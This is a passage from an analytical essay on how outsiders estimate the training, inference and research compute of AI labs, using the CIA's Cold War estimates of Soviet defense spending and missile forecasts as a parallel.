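Google says in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on disclosure, that it withholds the number because FLOP figures together with parameters "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". The concern is real, because anyone who knows a model's compute and active parameters can use the formula to get the number of training tokens, dividing the compute by six times the parameters. A compute figure on its own reveals much less, since it could describe a small model trained on a lot of text or a large model trained on less. Ritchie asks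 for only that figure, which she argues companies already have to calculate for regulators and could publish immediately. In *AI leaders say they want transparency* (2026), Bachler, Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina go further and call for publication to be compulsory.

Companies started to publish other measurements in 2026. In September Anthropic began reporting how it divides its compute, starting with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI published the history of its pretraining loss in November, and Anthropic responded with its own in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. None of these publications gives the FLOP used to train a particular model.

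Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The company didn't list which models it meant, so the largest may have used more.

### What counts as training

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This and other later stages are called post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so an estimator could ignore post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new reasoning methods changed this by letting developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. By one estimate, post-training compute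 could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 percent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months, though the researchers doubted that such growth could last much more than a year.

This also made it riskier to guess a new model's compute from its predecessors. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation. Extending that pattern from the estimate for GPT-4 would put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which it had estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If so, the extrapolation would be more than 30 times too high.

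To count the operations used in reinforcement learning, an estimator needs to know how much text the model produced in its attempts, which developers rarely publish. They may publish only a comparison between models. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI reported that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. An estimator can't calculate the amount for Grok 4 from this ratio without knowing the amount for Grok 3.

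Chip time is also less informative for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, so the chips do less arithmetic per second. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on H800 chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The geometric midpoints of the two reinforcement learning ranges differ by a factor of about three.

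Suppose that half of Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours went to pretraining at 40 percent utilization and half to reinforcement learning at 10 percent, all in 16-bit numbers. The total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of the published estimate. Reinforcement learning would account for half of the chip time but only a fifth of the operations. The even split is invented for the example, but any run with a lot of reinforcement learning would show the same effect. Reinforcement learning's share of the training depends on whether one measures hours or FLOP.

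Synthetic data raises a different problem. A developer can have a large model generate text and then train a smaller model on it. This is called distillation if the aim is to make the small model imitate the large one. Suppose a small model with 100 billion active parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens, half of them generated by a large model with a trillion active parameters that was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter.

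| What the estimator includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 10^24 |
| Also writing the synthetic text | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Also training the large model | 1.4 × 10^26 |

The largest answer is 23 times the smallest, even though every input is exact. Epoch AI asks whether to include the large model's training but doesn't settle the question. Including it seems reasonable if a company trained the large model mainly to produce the small one. It makes less sense if the large model is also a product, because the same computation would then count toward several models.

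The large model may even belong to someone else. Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to distill it. Monitoring MiniMax's own chips would reveal none of the computation that went into Claude. A law based on training compute has to define which computation counts, and an outside estimator then has to find out whether each piece of work meets that definition.

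Researchers also differ on what they count as training compute. Epoch AI's database counts pretraining and any pretrained models used as components, and records fine-tuning (later training of an existing model) in a separate column. For their cost study, Denain and Wu combine pretraining and post-training in one figure. This difference hardly mattered when post-training was 1 percent of the total.

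### Utilization and number format as hidden prices

When compute is estimated from chip time, utilization and number format serve as conversion factors, like the ruble-dollar ratios in the CIA's estimates. Those ratios were off by about a factor of two for much of Soviet weapons spending. Mistaking 8-bit training for 16-bit produces an error of the same size, and that error may grow with newer chips. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas older chips were usually twice as fast.

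Nesov's own estimates show how several hidden factors can be wrong at once. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit numbers, partly by working out what size of model would fit Anthropic's profit margins on running it. Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26, which a company researcher confirmed includes reinforcement learning, made that look too high for most of them. Nesov's revised guess changes nearly everything:

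| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilization | 60–70% | About 40% |
| FLOP from the formula | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

If utilization is lower and chips serving customers do less useful work per hour, the price Anthropic charges has to cover more chip time, so the model must be smaller than Nesov had thought. The new numbers fit under the ceiling, but so would many other combinations. In 1976 the CIA similarly had better evidence for the Soviet total than for its parts.

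The conversion factors also have to come from cases that may differ from the one being estimated. The CIA took ratios from goods whose Soviet prices it knew and applied them to missiles whose prices it didn't. Estimators of AI compute take utilization rates from training runs that developers have described and apply them to secret ones. An error in the rate can then affect the estimates for many models at once. Denain and Wu allow for this in their simulation by drawing one utilization rate at a time and applying it to every model, because they think it reflects general conditions in the industry more than the particular model.

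But utilization can't exceed 100 percent, whereas ruble prices had no such limit. An estimate that assumes 40 percent utilization can be at most 2.5 times too low because of that assumption, but it could be many times too high if the chips spent most of their time on reinforcement learning. Estimators of AI compute can also check utilization directly when a developer publishes parameters, tokens and chip-hours for the same model. They calculate the number of operations from the parameters and tokens, then divide it by the number the chips could have performed in those hours at their peak rate. They can't do this for the closed models of 2026 because they don't have those figures.

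## Separating training from inference and experiments

Even an exact count of a lab's chips doesn't show how much the lab uses them for training, experiments or serving customers, and the lab can change the mix from week to week. Analysts can try to estimate the share used to serve customers from token counts, revenue, cloud bills or electricity use. Company accounts are better evidence, but only a few companies have published them.

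### What a lab does with its chips

A final training run produces the model that a lab releases. Denain and Wu point out that the lab uses a lot of compute before that run begins. It tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. After releasing a model, the lab also needs chips to serve customers.

Research and inference overlap. Generating synthetic data and much of the work in reinforcement learning involve running a finished model, but both are research. Employees also use models. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. This was internal use if they used Meta's own models, but if they used another lab's, that lab would count it as serving a customer.

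Most of the hardware can be used for training, inference or experiments, so identifying it reveals little about which of these it is doing. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to different clouds and to four families of chips, made by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers are less flexible. Epoch AI notes that the labs may not control those chips and so may be unable to move them to research.

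### From tokens to chips

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose a lab processes 10^12 tokens a day on a model with 10^11 active parameters. That takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day. An H100 has a 16-bit peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 10 percent utilization it performs

10^15 × 0.1 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP a day

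and the lab needs about 23,000 of them. The table shows how the number of H100s changes with the two assumptions.

| Active parameters | 5% utilization | 10% utilization | 30% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 14,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 billion | 46,000 | 23,000 | 7,700 |
| 1 trillion | 460,000 | 230,000 | 77,000 |

The largest result is 200 times the smallest, although the number of tokens is the same in every case. Labs rarely publish either input for a closed model. The formula also omits attention, which relates each token to the text before it and takes more compute as the text gets longer.

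Utilization is hard to guess because a model handles a request in two stages. It first processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chips read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. One read can serve many users, but with few users the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory.

Epoch AI worked this out for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one reading takes about 0.87 milliseconds (ms). For B simultaneous requests, each with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the times are

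arithmetic ≈ 1.5 × B ms

memory transfers ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B ms

The rack can do arithmetic and transfer data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the total time. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 ms and the transfers take 919 ms, so the chips run at 16 percent of their peak rate. At about 870 users, the two times are equal and utilization would in theory reach 100 percent. To estimate utilization, an outsider who knew the model and the chips exactly would therefore still need to know how many users shared each rack.

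Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic rate and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. An outsider also can't be sure whether a provider uses speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Most providers probably do, and it raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

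With these corrections, Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for such requests. If each request had 128,000 input tokens, the chips could produce only 500 million, or 40 times fewer. Most of that difference comes from the extra input. Counting input and output together, the chips would process about 180 billion tokens a second in the first case and 65 billion in the second. So an estimator needs to know whether a published token count includes input.

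Google has said it serves 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms, a figure that very likely counts input tokens as well as output. If the average model had 100 billion active parameters and ran at 10 percent utilization, Google would need 2.4 million H100s, or 60 percent of the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents it had in operation at the end of 2025. With 10 billion active parameters and 40 percent utilization, it would need only 60,000. The second case may be closer for search summaries, which a small model could write, but Google's token count is compatible with both.

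### Why the Inference Performance Index departs from FLOP/s

H100e measure only how fast chips can do arithmetic, so they can misrepresent how many customers a lab could serve. For example, a rack of GB300s has a peak 4-bit arithmetic rate 50 percent higher than a rack of GB200s, but both read memory at 576 terabytes a second. If memory speed were the only limit, both racks would produce tokens at the same rate. In practice the GB300 rack would probably be faster, because its memory is about 50 percent larger and can hold more users' requests at once, but the FLOP/s figures alone can't show how much faster.

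Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to deal with this. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the index compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Communication matters because a large model is spread over many chips, which must exchange results for every token.

This index is the basis for the estimate of 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit operations. The size of the gap is uncertain. In May, Epoch AI used a simpler model and estimated that inference capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, with little difference between short and long requests.

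The index measures how much inference a set of chips could do if they did nothing else. It therefore gives a better ceiling on a lab's service to customers than a count of H100e does, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity the lab uses for research.

### Revenue, cloud bills and electricity

A lab's revenue divided by its price per token gives the number of tokens it sold, but prices vary widely between models. Some engineers at Apple can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that this buys about 5 million output tokens at the price of Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at the price of Kimi K2.6. An estimator who doesn't know which models customers chose could be wrong by a factor of five. Free users add to the error, because they use tokens without paying for them.

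An estimator can skip the token count and go straight to spending:

inference spending = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40 percent. Epoch AI inferred from these figures that Anthropic spent the other 60 percent of its revenue, $2.7 billion, on inference.

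This ratio can go out of date within months. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sixty percent of that is $9.8 billion, more than the company's whole compute bill. Downing reports that less than a third of the bill went on serving customers, so the old ratio gives an estimate more than three times the reported amount. Part of the gap may arise because a gross margin can include costs other than compute.

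The ratio of total compute spending to revenue is no steadier. Anthropic's compute spending was twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of revenue a year later. By Forlini's figures, it was 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) put it at 58 percent in the third quarter.

Cloud bills are good evidence of a lab's total compute, but they usually combine research and serving. They also differ in whether they include inference sold through cloud companies, which appears in Anthropic's bill but was missing from OpenAI's before 2026. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips and OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue.

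Epoch AI used Anthropic's payments to its cloud partners, reportedly $360 million in 2025, to estimate how much of Anthropic's compute served the partners' customers. The partners receive about half of the gross margin on sales to those customers. If that margin is between 40 and 80 percent, their share is 20 to 40 percent of revenue, so the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion, which implies that about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute served the partners' customers. For OpenAI, the missing chips could raise the company's own total by up to about 25 percent.

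Electricity use shows that chips are running but not what they are running. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each H100 and its supporting equipment, so the 23,000 chips in the example would draw about 34 MW, and a training run on the same chips could draw about as much. Customer demand varies with the time of day, which might help to identify a site that only serves customers, but a lab can run research when demand is low. Estimating tokens from electricity also requires the energy used per token. This is about 0.8 watt-hours per thousand tokens in the example and, like the number of chips needed, changes with model size and utilization.

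### The labs' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Its later estimates for the three companies total about 3.5 million H100e. That is 22 percent of the world total if chips take one quarter to install and 29 percent if they take two, so uncertainty about installation time accounts for nearly the whole range. Errors in the three companies' figures would widen the range. Including the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add about 5 percentage points.

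Compute use by Google DeepMind and Meta's lab is harder to estimate, because their parent companies use AI chips for many other things. As a first guess, Epoch AI gives each lab half of its parent's compute, which together makes about 15 percent of the world total. The guess for Google depends on how much of the cloud business's half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers and how much of the other half is unrelated to DeepMind. Google hasn't published either amount. DeepMind's models would account for more than half of Google's compute only if the cloud business used more compute for Gemini than the rest of Google used for unrelated work, which Epoch AI suspects is not the case.

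By outside estimates, Meta split its compute about 50-50 between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg then promised the company's new lab "industry-leading levels of compute", so frontier AI's share has probably risen.

By these figures, the five labs used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for recommendations, images, audio and biology. The world's chip total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute goes into the most advanced models, even if every chip counted exists.

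### How labs divide their spending

The best evidence on how developers split compute between research and serving customers comes from company accounts and reports about them. The table uses figures that Epoch AI compiled for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The OpenAI row uses Denain and Wu's figure for research and counts the rest of the company's reported $6.8 billion cloud bill as the cost of serving customers, which is an assumption.

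| Company and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The rows for the two Chinese companies are the most reliable, because the companies published those figures when they sold shares to the public. Anthropic's filing for the first half of 2026 fits the pattern, since most of the company's compute went to research even though its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year.

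Final training runs accounted for a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. For the Chinese companies, they took research spending from the share-sale documents and compared it with the training cost of models released about a quarter later. They calculated the training cost from each model's FLOP, an assumed utilization and an assumed price per chip-hour.

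A single model can change the result. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40 percent of the company's total for final training runs. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to 12.2 percent of MiniMax's research total. This understates the share for the remaining models, because the research total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo.

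Adding up the compute used to train a lab's published models greatly understates the lab's total compute use. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million, a tenth of its spending on research compute and about 7 percent of its cloud bill. Research compute costs about 10 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 8 times as much at Z.ai and 4 times as much at MiniMax, so an estimator can't safely apply any of these multipliers to a lab that has published no accounts.

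These are also shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would be different because chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to fix mistakes. If final runs took 10 percent of the spending at 40 percent utilization, and everything else ran at 20 percent, the final runs would account for 18 percent of the FLOP.

If an estimator knows a lab's total compute and can estimate how much of it serves customers, subtraction gives the amount used for research. This works fairly well when serving is the smaller part. If serving is estimated at a third of the total, and that estimate may be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, research takes between 50 and 78 percent. The method is useless for final training runs, because a modest error in the estimate for any of the larger uses would exceed all the compute those runs take.

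### Soviet research and mixed-use plants

Soviet plants that made both civilian and military goods posed a similar problem. An analyst who knew a plant's size and workforce could not tell how much of its effort went into weapons. The CIA's building-block method largely avoided the problem by counting finished weapons, so analysts did not need to know what else a plant made.

William Lee's alternative, which subtracted civilian machinery from total Soviet output, was more sensitive to estimation errors. Suppose a country makes 100 billion rubles of machinery, 75 billion of it civilian. An analyst who overestimates the civilian part by 10 percent will get 17.5 billion for the military instead of 25 billion, which is 30 percent too low.

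Counting finished weapons didn't help analysts estimate military research, which left few objects to count. They could follow a missile's test flights, but not the designs that engineers abandoned on paper. The CIA had to rely on Soviet financial figures, and it rated the resulting estimates "of the lowest confidence". One figure was a total for science and technology spending that a senior Soviet official had cited in 1975, and analysts had to remove its overlaps with the other figures.

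The ruble estimate for research hardly changed in the 1976 revision because it didn't depend on the ruble-dollar ratios, so its stability doesn't show that it was accurate. Analysts calculated the dollar version by dividing the ruble figure by ratios for industries such as missiles and aircraft, so that version did depend on the ratios.

Research made up about 20 percent of the CIA's ruble total and 10 percent of its dollar total. If the true research figure had been 50 percent higher, the ruble total would have risen by only 10 percent and the dollar total by 5. The same error would change an AI lab's total more, because research takes 60 percent or more of the compute spending at all four companies in the table. But AI research needs chips, which outsiders can at least count as part of the lab's total, whereas much of the Soviet effort consisted of people working in laboratories and design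 offices.

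## Recognizing a change of trend

Even estimators who know how large a quantity is today can take years to notice that its growth rate has changed. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in about 1975. The CIA kept projecting growth of 4 to 5 percent a year in total defense spending until 1982, and reported the change only in 1983.

### The procurement plateau

Noren recounts that in 1977, the year after revising its ruble prices, the CIA expected Soviet defense spending to keep growing at its recent rate "because of programs in train". Analysts saw that a slowing economy might persuade some Soviet leaders to spend less. But procurement, the purchase of weapons and equipment, had already leveled off.

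In April 1981 the CIA finished a much larger study, *The Development of Soviet Military Power*, which drew on more than 40 research projects. The agency concluded that the buildup had kept a steady pace since Leonid Brezhnev came to power in 1964, and in its main projection that pace continued through the 1980s. It also considered three less likely futures, two in which spending grew faster and one in which it fell. It did not consider slower growth, although spending had been growing more slowly for about five years.

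In 1982 the agency again expected the historical growth rate to last until at least 1985, and thought growth might speed up in response to American rearmament. Analysts who forecast the Soviet economy that year assumed defense spending would grow by 4.5 percent a year. On that assumption, consumption per person would fall after 1985.

A second look at the estimates, also in 1982, showed that procurement had been flat since the mid-1970s. The agency published this in 1983, first in a comparison of Soviet and American spending in dollars and then, in July, in a paper on Soviet spending alone. CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the National Security Council, gives the corrected figures. Total spending had grown about 5 percent a year from 1965 to 1975 and about 3 percent a year since then. Procurement, which made up two-fifths of the total, had grown less than 1 percent a year since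 the mid-1970s. In dollars, the Soviet effort was 50 percent larger than the American one in 1976 but only 15 percent larger in 1983, partly because American spending was growing faster.

### Why it took seven years

Noren concludes that the agency "missed the boat". Its analysts knew Soviet weapons programs well, and in 1981 they believed they had identified about 85 percent of the new systems the Soviets would introduce that decade. But a list of coming weapons doesn't show when each will be ready or how many the factories will deliver each year. Their 1981 study also reported that Soviet weapons plants had expanded by nearly 60 percent since 1965, which is evidence of capacity rather than output.

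When Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing, the change was hard to notice because purchases stayed high. By the CIA's later count, the Soviets bought 1,100 ICBMs, 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks between 1976 and 1983. Anyone watching Soviet bases would have seen new weapons arriving throughout those years.

The slowdown was also small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. If growth falls below the expected rate, the gap between the projection and the truth widens each year. It exceeds a given error factor after

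years = ln(error factor) ÷ ln(expected growth ÷ actual growth)

where both growth rates are annual multiples. With expected growth of 4.5 percent (1.045), actual growth of 3 percent (1.03) and an error of 10 percent (1.1), the answer is 6.6 years. An error that stays the same every year doesn't matter here, because it cancels out when analysts compare one year with another. Only the part that varies counts, and the 10 percent is an assumption, so the close match with the actual delay may be a coincidence. Procurement alone would have shown the change sooner, since its growth fell further.

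Estimates for the most recent years are usually the least certain. In 1985 the CIA thought growth had picked up again in the previous year or two, but warned that its evidence for those years was weaker. It was more confident in general trends than in year-to-year changes.

The agency also took time to review the estimated weapons counts behind the new figures before publishing them, and senior officials resisted the result. But at most about a year and a half passed between the second look and the July 1983 paper, so most of the delay came before analysts had found the plateau.

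They were unsure what had caused the slowdown, but suggested technical problems with new weapons, shortages of energy and raw materials, transport bottlenecks and perhaps a decision to spend less. According to Noren, a later draft argued that Soviet planners had most plausibly built the slowdown into their plan for 1976 to 1980, but the agency never published it. If the draft was right, the programs the CIA was relying on in 1977 already included planned slower growth.

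Analysts still tended to expect faster growth after the revision. One of the 1985 papers estimated that planned modernization would raise Soviet defense costs by as much as 4 percent a year over the next decade, twice the growth rate at the time.

### The CIA's reviews of its missile forecasts

The CIA was better at describing new missiles than at predicting how many the Soviets would deploy. *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, a declassified February 1976 review of the National Intelligence Estimates from 1966 to 1975, found that analysts had usually identified a new weapon's main characteristics soon after testing began and well before it entered service. But the estimates of the mid-1960s had missed the scale of the ICBM buildup, partly because analysts underestimated the political and military pressure to continue it.

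Analysts had made the opposite mistake with missile defenses. The Soviets had earlier deployed expensive air defenses with serious weaknesses, so analysts expected them to extend the flawed missile defense system around Moscow to other places, but they didn't.

A second review, in April 1989, covers forecasts of the forces that could attack the United States. The table gives its main findings.

| Forecasts made in | Subject | Result |
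|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | Number of ballistic missiles | Much too high |
| Mid-1960s | Number of ICBMs | Too low |
| 1970s | Missiles and bombers, within treaty limits | Accurate |
| 1970–77 | Nuclear weapons they carried | True number within the forecast range |
| 1974–86 | Speed of replacing old weapons | Too high in every estimate |

The accurate forecasts owed a lot to arms control. Once the two countries had agreed on ceilings for missiles and bombers, analysts could assume that the Soviets would build up to the limit and stay there.

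Luck also helped. In the mid-1970s, analysts underestimated by about half how many warheads submarine missiles would eventually carry, but greatly overestimated how fast the Soviets would deploy new missiles. The two errors offset each other, so the total looked right.

The replacement forecasts show how long forecasters can keep using a wrong rate. In 1975 the agencies predicted that the Soviets would replace over 90 percent of their missiles and bombers by 1985, but they replaced less than 60 percent. In 1985 the agencies predicted that virtually all the ICBMs would be new within ten years. By the 1989 review, more than a third of that period had passed and only about 10 percent were new.

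Analysts expected new weapons too early and overestimated how many would be deployed each year. Of 17 systems, they expected ten too early, dated six correctly and expected one too late. The agencies had underestimated the rapid buildup of the late 1960s before it happened. They then based their deployment forecasts on it for more than a decade after it ended, but the Soviets never came close to that pace again.

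The 1976 review could not have caught this second mistake. The overestimates of modernization had begun in 1974, but nobody could yet compare those forecasts with the outcome, so the review reported no recent problems in estimating force levels. Its main criticism, that earlier estimates had understated Soviet determination, may have made analysts more willing to believe high numbers.

The 1989 reviewers recommended comparing each new forecast with all the forecasts from the previous ten years. Analysts had been comparing each forecast with the previous one and making a small adjustment, which can hide the fact that the projected trend has been wrong for a long time.

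### Growth in AI computing capacity

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI computing capacity that seem to conflict. Using data from January 2026, it estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October, it reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

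Both rates come from quarterly chip sales, although the researchers present the first as growth in the total. The rates differ mainly in the period they cover. A single line fitted from 2022 onward averages the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed, and the later rate falls just outside the line's interval. That interval allows for scatter around a constant trend but not for a change in the trend. Someone who projected sales two years ahead at 3.3-fold growth, when they were growing 2.5-fold, would overestimate them by 74 percent.

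The total also reacts more slowly than the additions. If chips are never retired, and all growth rates are annual multiples, then

growth of stock = 1 + growth of additions × (1 − 1 ÷ last year's growth of stock)

Suppose the stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year. The table shows how its growth changes if additions slow down or stop growing.

| Growth of yearly additions | Stock growth, first year | Second year | Third year |
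|---|---|---|---|
| Still 3.3-fold | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Slows to 2.5-fold | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Even if companies bought only as much computing power as the year before, the world's total would still rise by 70 percent. A levelling-off in purchases is much harder to see when a stock grows slowly. If an arsenal has been growing by 4.5 percent a year and purchases stop rising, it will still grow by 4.3 percent the next year, so a count of weapons in the field would barely show the change.

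The formula also suggests that the stock's growth was already slowing in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled that year and that the capacity added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. If both figures are right, the stock grew nearly fourfold in 2024.

Epoch AI sees some signs in the quarterly data that additions have slowed further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had reported no revenue from them by July. Growth can also vary widely from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a rate that would mean 16-fold growth over a year.

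Records also rise unevenly. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months on average since August 2024, but it stayed at 100,000 H100 equivalents from early September 2024 until mid-February 2025 and then doubled at once. An observer in January 2025 could have mistaken that pause for a plateau.

Epoch AI forecasts capacity from companies' spending plans. The largest cloud companies were increasing investment by about 70 percent a year and forecasting similar growth for 2026, so Epoch AI expected capacity to roughly triple again. This is better evidence than the CIA had, because the companies publish what they spend. But the method resembles the CIA's reliance on programs already under way, and a company can cut its budget or finish a building late.

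### How many months an error hides

An error factor converts into months of growth as follows:

months = 12 × ln(error factor) ÷ ln(annual growth)

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table shows how far ahead or behind an estimate would be.

| Quantity and annual growth | Error factor 1.5 | Error factor 3 | Error factor 10 |
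|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added per quarter, 2.5-fold | 5 months | 14 months | 30 months |
| Total capacity, 3.3-fold | 4 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| Training compute, 5-fold | 3 months | 8 months | 17 months |

If an outsider's estimate for a typical frontier model is ten times too low, developers passed the estimated level about 17 months earlier.

The time needed to recognize a slowdown depends on the difference between the old and new growth rates, so it can be long even when growth is fast. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the formula used for Soviet spending implies that the gap between the old trend and actual compute would take 1.6 years to exceed an error factor of 3, and 3.3 years to exceed a factor of 10. Estimates for many models would shorten this time if their errors were independent.

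A shared error that changes over time can look like a trend. If developers all moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over two years, the same chips could do twice as many operations. An estimator who worked from chip time and missed the switch would put annual growth at 3.5-fold when it was actually fivefold.

### GPT-5 and the trend in training compute

Outsiders quickly noticed a break in the trend with GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, and seven weeks later, on 26 September, Epoch AI argued that it had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

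The break from the trend was large enough to recognize even with uncertain estimates. On the earlier trend, GPT-5 would have used more than 30 times the compute estimated for GPT-4.5. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, GPT-4.5 would still have used less compute than the trend implied for GPT-5. It is harder to establish from the numbers whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-4.5 "low-precision". The researchers relied partly on knowing that competition had left OpenAI little time to apply its new post-training methods to a larger model.

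A more gradual change took longer to become clear. In the same article, Epoch AI noted that most of the best models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth over that time would have increased it 56-fold. Training compute had continued to grow fivefold a year among the models that used the most, but those were not always the best ones.

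The drop at GPT-5 also did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI estimated that the company's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, because experiments used more compute. Soviet procurement had likewise stopped growing while total defense spending continued to rise.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, as OpenAI learned to scale up post-training. Outsiders have little evidence to test this, because most closed models from 2026 have no compute estimate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a year-old model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With fivefold annual growth, the record should have reached 2.5 × 10^27. Growth in developers' largest runs may have slowed, or developers may have made larger runs without publishing enough for anyone to estimate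 them. Outsiders can't tell which from the fivefold rate, because it covers the whole period since 2020 and Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

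## Rival estimators, pressure and concealment

The people who estimated Soviet military power often had a stake in the answer. Pentagon officials could use high figures to justify larger American budgets, and opponents of those budgets preferred low ones. This pressure explains only some of the errors, since estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Estimators of Chinese AI compute now face similar pressure and have similarly incomplete evidence.

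### The Pentagon's case for a heavier burden

In September 1975, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, argued that the CIA's ruble estimates were too low. The CIA raised them eight months later. Marshall's memo, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975) sent to a congressional committee, put the Soviet defense burden at 10 to 20 percent of total output. Past CIA studies had put it at 6 to 8 percent.

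Part of Marshall's argument was about prices. New intelligence suggested that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed, and the agency gave the same explanation for its own revision the next year. Soviet accounting also seemed to make weapons look cheap. Plants that made both military and civilian goods reportedly divided their overheads in proportion to labor costs. Weapons production used relatively more machinery and less labor, so this method shifted some of its costs onto civilian goods.

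Marshall also wanted to count more things as defense. For example, a program that prepared young people for military service employed 75,000 to 100,000 instructors but received no money from the defense budget.

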